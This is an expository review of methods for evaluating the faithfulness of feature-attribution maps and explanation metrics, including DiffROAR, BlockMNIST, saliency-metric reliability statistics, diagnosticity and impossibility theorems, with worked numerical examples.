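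Their first test, DiffROAR, uses a trained network's gradients to rank the pixels of every image. It makes one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with all other pixels set to zero. It then trains a new network on each copy:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

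If the new networks reach 70% with the top pixels and 55% with the bottom ones, the score is +15 percentage points. A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

Shah and colleagues used SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet. They varied $k$ from 5 to 100 and averaged the score over five runs at each level. For ordinary networks with two hidden layers trained on SVHN, the score was positive at every level below 100%. At 100% it has to be zero, because both copies contain the whole image. But the assumption did not hold for ordinary networks in general, and Shah and colleagues describe some of the violations as gross. The gradients of adversarially trained networks satisfied it consistently.

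Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures which pixels are useful to a new network, but the original network may have used different ones. Shah and colleagues recognise that a conclusive test requires knowing which features carry the information, so they built BlockMNIST.

Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten digit, and the other, the null block, always contains the same pattern, a square with two diagonals. Only the digit distinguishes the classes, so any network with better than chance accuracy must use it. The gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and fully connected network highlighted both blocks, while those of their adversarially trained counterparts highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block.

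Shah and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' maps to feature leakage: a gradient highlights the places where informative features appear in other images, as well as where they appear in this one. A linear model shows how this can happen. Let $t$ and $b$ be the pixels of the top and bottom blocks, and let the model apply the same digit detector $v$ to both:

$$f(t, b) = v \cdot t + v \cdot b$$

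If the null pattern $n$ does not trigger the detector ($v \cdot n = 0$), the output depends only on the digit, whichever block it is in. But the gradient is $v$ for both blocks in every image, so half of the attribution falls on the null block, which contributes nothing to the output. Shah and colleagues prove that this leakage also occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data.

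The linear model's gradient is correct as a derivative. Drawing a stroke in the null block would change the output, because the detector is active there too. The mistake is to treat sensitivity to a possible change as evidence for the actual prediction.

This also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker can alter pixels in both blocks, so a network that responds to changes in the null block is easier to fool. A deeper network can learn to recognise the null pattern and ignore that block. Its gradient in that block is then small, and the map matches what the prediction relies on.

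On this account, both networks' gradients may describe their sensitivity accurately, and adversarial training changed the network so that the inputs it is sensitive to are the ones it uses as evidence. A researcher could check this by adding faint strokes to the null block and measuring how much each network's output changes. If only the ordinary network's output changes, the difference between the maps reflects a real difference between the models.

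### Boxes and image grids

Localisation scores measure whether a map highlights a region the researcher has marked, usually a box around the object. The pointing game counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box. Other scores measure the share of positive attribution inside it. If the box covers 40% of the image, a random pixel falls inside it 40% of the time, and a method that always picks the centre may do much better.

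Rao and colleagues point out that scores based on a box around the object assume that the model relies only on what is inside the box, although networks are known to use context as well. For ordinary photographs, localisation therefore measures plausibility rather than what the model used.

The same measurement can be evidence about faithfulness if the dataset is designed for it. BAM's object classifier can't infer the object from the scene, so positive evidence for the correct object should come from the pasted region, and scoring the map against a box around that region tests whether it does. For the scene classifier, a high score on the same box would be a warning that the map may not be faithful.

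In the image grids that Rao and colleagues used for AggAtt, a network can respond to similar features in several cells, so attribution outside the target cell isn't necessarily wrong. Their stricter test, DiFull, passes each of the four images through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head. Each image can then affect only its own head's output, so any attribution for that output that falls on the other three images must be wrong. They also put two images of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class.

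Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer as usual, did well on the ordinary grids but failed this check. It averages the gradients over the whole grid, so it highlighted both images of the class even though only one could affect the output. Gradient-based methods at the input layer were nearly perfect on DiFull, because the gradient for a disconnected image is exactly zero, but on the ordinary grids their positive scores fell outside the target image almost as often as inside it.

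DiFull only identifies scores that can't be right. A map that scatters its scores at random inside the target image would also pass this test perfectly. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge the scores within that image, since nobody knows which parts of it the network used.

Noise can lower localisation on the ordinary grids even when the map has the right information. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps of a VGG-11, so that neighbouring positive and negative scores cancelled, greatly improved their localisation. It also raised the rank correlation between their localisation scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.34 to 0.80, so images that were hard for one method were more likely to be hard for the other.

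For gradient times input, blurring helped on a VGG-11 without batch normalisation but not on one with it. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation scrambles the signs of the contributions. Comparing two such networks could therefore show a gap in localisation that reflects how well the method suits each network rather than which parts of the image each network uses.

### Signals that the user does not know about

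A researcher who has planted a mark can measure the attribution on it directly, but in practice the user of a map rarely knows where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted spurious signals, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the real task, and verified that their models relied on them. They then assessed whether attribution maps, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples would reveal this reliance to a user who didn't know about the signal.

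None of these types of explanation worked when the signal was unknown, especially when it was as inconspicuous as a blurred background. Blur is particularly hard to identify from an attribution map, which can show that the background mattered but not whether its blur, colour or content was responsible. A viewer who sees a highlighted background may reasonably assume that the model is using the scenery.

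Attribution maps also pointed to spurious signals that the model did not rely on. These false alarms can make a warning unreliable when few models have the fault. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 100 models rely on a spurious mark. A method flags eight of those 10 and 27 (30%) of the other 90, so only eight of the 35 flagged models have the fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues did in their 2022 study. Its subtitle, a direct reply to them, states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Both studies compare explanations from models trained with and without the spurious signal. Their conclusions are compatible if maps contain traces of the signal that a statistic can detect but a person would overlook. Such traces would be less useful to someone with a single suspicious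 model and no clean model for comparison.

Comparing training settings is an easier case because the researcher has two groups of models. If their maps differ by more than the seed baseline, the researcher can look for the reason even without suspecting a particular signal. Blurring or replacing the background would then show whether the models really respond differently.

When a feature is planted in the data, a method's failure to find it is stronger evidence than success. A method that misses a bright mark in a fixed corner is unlikely to find a subtle texture that varies in position and overlaps with the object, but finding the mark does not show that a method can find the texture. The test is therefore most informative when the planted feature resembles the signal of interest in size, visibility and position.

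A study of augmentation, for example, could include some models trained with a planted mark as a control. Suppose the maps place 12% of their attribution on the mark for models that rely on it, and 3% for models trained without it, because the mark has sharp edges. The 3% is the false-alarm level, and the nine-point gap has to be large compared with the variation between seeds. If the gap appears with ordinary training but vanishes with augmentation, the researcher should first check whether the augmented models still rely on the mark. If removing it lowers their accuracy as much as it does for the ordinarily trained models, the method has become less able to detect the mark, and a change in the other maps could have the same cause.

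## How far the quality metrics themselves can be trusted

A quality metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here is faithfulness. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough. For example, a score for how closely a map follows the photograph's edges would be the same every time, but it would rank an edge detector highest even though an edge detector doesn't use the model at all.

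Checking a metric's validity directly would require the true attribution map, which nobody has for an ordinary network. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) therefore tested the metrics' reliability in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using statistics from psychological testing. They had first tried to create true maps with rule-generated images, but this restricted them to very simple models, whose results did not match those from a more complex network.

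### Agreement between images

In their analogy, each attribution method is a test, each image is a rater, and the metric is the marking scheme. If the metric is reliable, it should rank the methods in roughly the same order across different images.

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy. They computed attribution maps for all 10,000 test images using plain gradients, gradient times input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation and gives no negative scores. They used an edge detector as a control.

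Two of their metrics delete up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels and average the drop in confidence. One deletes the highest-scored pixels first, so a large drop is better, and the other starts with the lowest-scored, so a small drop is better. A third metric deletes pixels one at a time, from a random sample of 100, and correlates each pixel's score with the drop it causes. They ran every metric with deleted pixels filled in two ways, with the dataset's average colour and with random colours.

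They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings of the methods and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. For many images and no ties, it is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between two images' rankings. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychology then predicts how well the methods' average ranks over one random sample of $n$ images would correlate with those over another:

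$$\frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

The table gives the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues measured without the edge detector, and the formula's predictions for samples of 5 and 100 images.

| Metric and fill-in | Alpha | Predicted, 5 images | Predicted, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first, average colour | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Highest scores first, random colours | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
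| Lowest scores first, average colour | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Lowest scores first, random colours | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Single-pixel correlation, average colour | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Single-pixel correlation, random colours | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest alpha to 0.48, because its scores were fairly consistently poor across images. This is still well below 0.65, a common threshold for acceptable agreement. An average over five images is weak evidence of which method would do best on the next five. Tomsett and colleagues correctly conclude that a dataset average is a poor guide to which method is best for a particular new image, but the predictions for 100 images show that the average itself can still be very stable.

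A stable average can also be wrong. Gradient times input did best when Tomsett and colleagues deleted the highest-scored pixels first and filled them with the average colour. It did worst when they deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in that test. The confidence intervals of these averages were very narrow, so using more images would not have resolved the conflict.

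The test deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first, which affects the methods differently. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition give low scores to large patches of uniform colour, and filling those with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP also produce negative scores, so the test starts by deleting the apparent evidence against the class. This should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 99% on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for a rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, gradient times input and SHAP both did better than a random order.

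Across images, the correlation between scores from the two deletion orders ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. Because a high score is good in one test and bad in the other, a positive correlation means a method tends to do well in one test on the images where it does badly in the other. A likely reason is that, for some images, deleting almost any pixel lowers the model's confidence, so both scores are high whatever the map shows.

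These results come from one network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues present them only as proof that metrics can be unreliable. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to maps that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Most of its eight metrics ranked the methods consistently across inputs, so low agreement between images is not inevitable. But the scores of different methods did not rise and fall together across inputs. That is weaker evidence against a metric, because one method may really work better on some inputs and another on others.

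### Uninformative maps that score well

A simple way to expose a metric's poor validity is to test it on a map that contains no information about the model. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* does this with Fake-CAM, which, according to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, gives the same weight to every pixel except one.

Fake-CAM does extremely well on Average Drop, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the image is multiplied by the map. Multiplying by Fake-CAM's map leaves the image almost intact, so the drops reported in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) are only 0.15% to 0.38%. Fake-CAM also gets a perfect score for coherency, the correlation between a map and the map recomputed for the masked image.

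The study's remedy is a combined score, ADCC, the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 minus complexity, and 1 minus Average Drop. If complexity is the average value of the map, a 224 by 224 Fake-CAM with a single zero has a complexity of $1 - 1/50{,}176$. Its combined score is then about

$$\frac{3}{1 + 50{,}176 + 1} \approx 0.00006$$

or 0.006%, which fits the 0.01% that the study reports. The harmonic mean works here because one value close to zero pulls the whole score down.

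Other uninformative maps can avoid this penalty. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reports naive maps that do well on both complexity and Average Drop. One example might be a map with a value of 0.3 at nearly every pixel. It has low complexity and only darkens the photograph, so Average Drop will also be low if the network still recognises dark photographs.

Average Drop is particularly risky for comparing training settings. If retraining only makes Grad-CAM maps broader, they will hide less of each image, and Average Drop will probably improve even if the maps are no more faithful.

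In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared nine attribution methods with three uninformative maps: random scores, the output of an edge detector, and a fixed bright spot in the centre. They used 14 metrics and tested two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three uninformative maps low.

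The central spot is not a completely fair control, because objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre. A spot there may rank pixels better than chance even though it contains no information about the model. The random map has no such advantage, yet two deletion metrics ranked it highly for the ResNet-50s. Scattered black pixels disturb edges and textures across the whole image, so a deletion test may partly measure how much the order of deletion damages the image.

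One of those two metrics, Selectivity, deletes whole patches instead of single pixels. Its ranking of the methods hardly changed with the fill-in. Rank correlations between black, white and two kinds of random fill-in were above 0.85, while some correlations for the single-pixel metric were below 0.2. Selectivity was the most reliable of the faithfulness metrics in this respect, but it still ranked random scores above some real methods.

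No pair of faithfulness metrics correlated significantly on all the networks and datasets. Concentration statistics agreed much better. The rankings by the Gini index and by entropy had a Kendall's tau between 0.94 and 1.0, although Myana and colleagues found methods on which these two statistics conflict.

### Testing a metric with known changes and known pairs

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) uses MetaQuantus, a tool that tests metrics without true attribution maps by making small changes and disruptive ones. A good metric's results should stay similar after the small changes and shift after the disruptive ones.

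A metric should stay steady under faint noise and change when the model is badly damaged. One that fails either check is a poor choice, but one that passes both may be measuring something other than faithfulness. For example, a score that returned the model's confidence without using the map might pass both.

Diagnosticity is closer to a test of validity. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define it as the probability that a metric $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

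$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. A metric that ranked $u$ and $v$ at random would get 0.5.

Estimating diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues use random scores as the less faithful explanation. They can't be certain that the real explanation is more faithful in every pair, but they prove that if it is more faithful with a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the error in the estimated diagnosticity is below $\varepsilon$.

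Telling an attribution method's scores from random ones is easy, so high diagnosticity doesn't show that a metric can distinguish between two good methods. Even so, common metrics have done poorly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. New versions that account for the size of each token's score reached 0.53 and 0.46. If ties count as failures, they could explain part of the shortfall.

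Diagnosticity also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. The study suggests that larger training sets may have made some models more sensitive to task-specific words. If so, the same metric could work better for one training setting than for another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, replace random scores with explanations that are wrong for a known reason. They edit a language model in two ways so that both versions give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. An explanation that mentions "researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

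Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics that measure how faithful a model's written explanations are, using four tasks and two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored each metric on diagnosticity, which is how often it rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one, so chance is 0.5. The design could be adapted to attribution maps. Only one metric scored above 0.5 on every task with both models. It rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the prediction changes. Its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.61, and only five of the eight were significantly above 0.5. No metric was significantly better than chance on the task that required several steps of reasoning. Another metric replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how much the prediction changes. On the fact-checking task, it scored 0.82 for Qwen and 0.28 for Gemma, so it usually rated the faithful explanation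 higher for Qwen and the unfaithful one higher for Gemma.

Diagnosticity also depends on the form of a metric's output. When the same metric recorded only whether the answer changed, its diagnosticity for Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.008, because most pairs were then tied and ties count as failures.

This test depends on whether the edits work. For the main results, Zaman and Srivastava put the false facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. They checked the edits by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the two explanations. The supposedly faithful explanation was nearly always more probable in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in the analogy task, so the analogy scores are hard to interpret.

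They also repeated three of the tasks with an editing method that changes the weights, and reported a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of fact-checking scores. Almost all of that agreement comes from two metrics with yes-or-no results, which score close to zero with either editing method. For the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.37, and the 0.82 for replaced reasoning falls to 0.46. The choice of editing method therefore matters more than the overall correlation suggests.

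### Metrics that test different claims

Correcting measurement errors won't make two metrics agree if they measure different things. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that many metrics disagree because they are based on different interpretations of what an explanation implies about the model. An explanation that highlights three words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that they are enough to produce it.

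In an invented example, a model's score depends on which of three features are present.

| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 1.0 |
| a and b | 0.6 |
| b and c | 0.9 |
| a only | 0.5 |
| c only | 0.2 |

One explanation names only feature a, and another names only feature c. Keeping only a lowers the score by 0.5, while keeping only c lowers it by 0.8, so the first explanation is better by sufficiency. Removing a lowers the score by 0.1, while removing c lowers it by 0.4, so the second is better by comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because a does more by itself than c does, but b and c together can almost replace a. Both results are correct for this model, so measuring either one more precisely would not remove the conflict.

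Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur even in a well-behaved model. Their example has four features, and adding a feature never lowers the model's output. Of three attribution maps for this model, one is best by sufficiency, another by comprehensiveness, and the third by infidelity, which measures how poorly the attribution scores predict changes in the output.

One account describes eight common criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the results. On this view, the criteria share a general idea of faithfulness and make it precise in different ways.

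Tomsett and colleagues found low correlations between metrics. If deleting the highest-scored pixels first tests a different claim from deleting the lowest-scored pixels first, the two tests don't have to agree, and a low correlation between them doesn't show that either is a bad measure of its own claim. That difference doesn't explain the low agreement between images within one metric, though.

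Quality scores can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim being tested or part of the measurement. Black pixels may be right for testing what happens when part of a picture goes dark. But if they only stand in for missing information, any effect of their unfamiliar appearance is a measurement error.

### What attribution scores alone cannot establish

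*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit that applies even when software computes a map exactly. The theorem covers methods that are both complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values have both properties.

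The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes these models as complex functions with many linear pieces, which large neural networks can represent. Under these assumptions, for any score a feature could have and any way the output could vary with that feature near the input, some model in the class has both.

Three invented models, each with one feature, show how this can happen. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0, so the Integrated Gradients score is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Each model's output is linear between 0 and 0.5, and linear again from 0.5 upwards.

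| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | −3 |

A and B have the same score, but increasing the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically near the input, but their scores have opposite signs. All three scores correctly describe the total change from the baseline.

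The theorem therefore rules out inferring a model's local behaviour from the scores without knowing something else about the model. A test that uses only the scores can't tell two models like A and B apart any better than random guessing. If two training settings produce the same Integrated Gradients map for an image, the models may still respond in opposite ways to a small change in the image, and different maps don't prove that the responses differ.

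Anyone who knew that the model was linear could recover its slope from the score, the input and the baseline. The theorem does not cover plain gradients and Grad-CAM because they do not satisfy completeness, but they have other problems.

Researchers can still test the model directly despite the theorem. Running A and B once each at 1.1 is enough to tell them apart. Removal tests and planted features also use the model's responses, so they can still be useful. They show only how the model responds to the changes tested, and when features interact, researchers may have to test many combinations. A map can help them decide which changes to try first.

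Sum-of-Parts proves a different limit, which applies to much simpler functions. When a single group of features acts together, one score per feature cannot describe the function, but scores for groups can. For such a model, a map that scores features individually will be incomplete even if the metric is perfect.

### From ranking methods to ranking models

Most of these checks test whether a metric can rank several explanations of the same model. To compare training settings, the metric must rank explanations of different models, which is harder.

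Suppose a researcher keeps only the three highest-scored words of a text and measures how much confidence each of two models retains. The researcher could report either the confidence retained or the confidence lost.

| Model | Confidence, full text | Confidence, three words | Confidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

For a given model and text, the confidence on the full text is fixed, so remaining confidence and lost confidence always rank explanations identically. They therefore have the same diagnosticity on any set of pairs in which both explanations are for the same model and text. But they disagree about which model is better, with model 1 ahead on remaining confidence and model 2 ahead on lost confidence. Experiments that compare explanations within one model cannot show which measure is right for comparing models.

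Shanklin and colleagues count two criteria as equivalent if one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other, where the scale and shift may depend on the model and the input. Replacing a criterion with an equivalent one preserves every ranking of explanations for one model, but can reverse a ranking of models.

The difference between Qwen and Gemma also suggests that a metric may identify faithful explanations more reliably for some models than for others. A researcher should therefore test the metric on models from both training settings before comparing them.

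One such test is to damage each model's maps by a known amount. In another invented example, model 1's maps score 0.40 on a removal metric when intact, 0.30 when half of the ranking is random, and 0.20 when all of it is. Model 2's maps score 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. The metric orders the maps correctly within each model, but model 2's half-random maps score higher than model 1's intact ones.

Subtracting the random score gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0 for both models. A difference in how the models respond to removal therefore explains the raw gap of 0.15 between their intact maps better than a difference in faithfulness does. Real results will rarely match this closely, and the intact maps might not be equally faithful. Models with planted features allow a stricter test, because the researcher partly knows what each map should show.

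### Reporting several metrics or choosing one

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several metrics because a single one could mislead, and Schiller and colleagues also conclude that no single metric is sufficient. Stassin and colleagues recommend trying several fill-ins as well. A result that holds across metrics and fill-ins is less likely to depend on an arbitrary choice.

Shanklin and colleagues would start with what the explanation is for. A doctor who sees only the highlighted part of an X-ray needs to know whether that part is enough to support the prediction, so sufficiency is the relevant metric. A developer who wants to know whether removing a suspected shortcut would change a prediction needs comprehensiveness. If the two metrics conflict, taking a majority vote among metrics would not help either person.

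The purpose doesn't always determine the choice. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

Shapley values assign 2 points of the joint effect to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Splitting the joint effect avoids counting it twice, but it can make errors harder for applicants to find. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of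 the notices supports using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but does not settle how to treat joint effects.

The two positions are compatible if researchers choose their main metric to fit the question before they see the results, and then vary whatever the question leaves open, such as the fill-in. Additional metrics are useful if each is chosen to answer a stated question. Adding one only because it is popular gives researchers another chance to find a favourable result.

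Combining metrics into one score can hide what changed in training. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.90 both before and after retraining. Before retraining, its confidence is 0.30 without the top-ranked region and 0.60 with only that region. Afterwards, it is 0.60 without the region and 0.90 with only the region. Comprehensiveness has worsened from 0.60 to 0.30, while the loss in sufficiency has improved from 0.30 to 0. Subtracting the sufficiency loss from comprehensiveness gives 0.30 both times. The separate values suggest that the model now has more than one adequate source of evidence. A researcher could check this by removing the top-ranked region and computing the map again.
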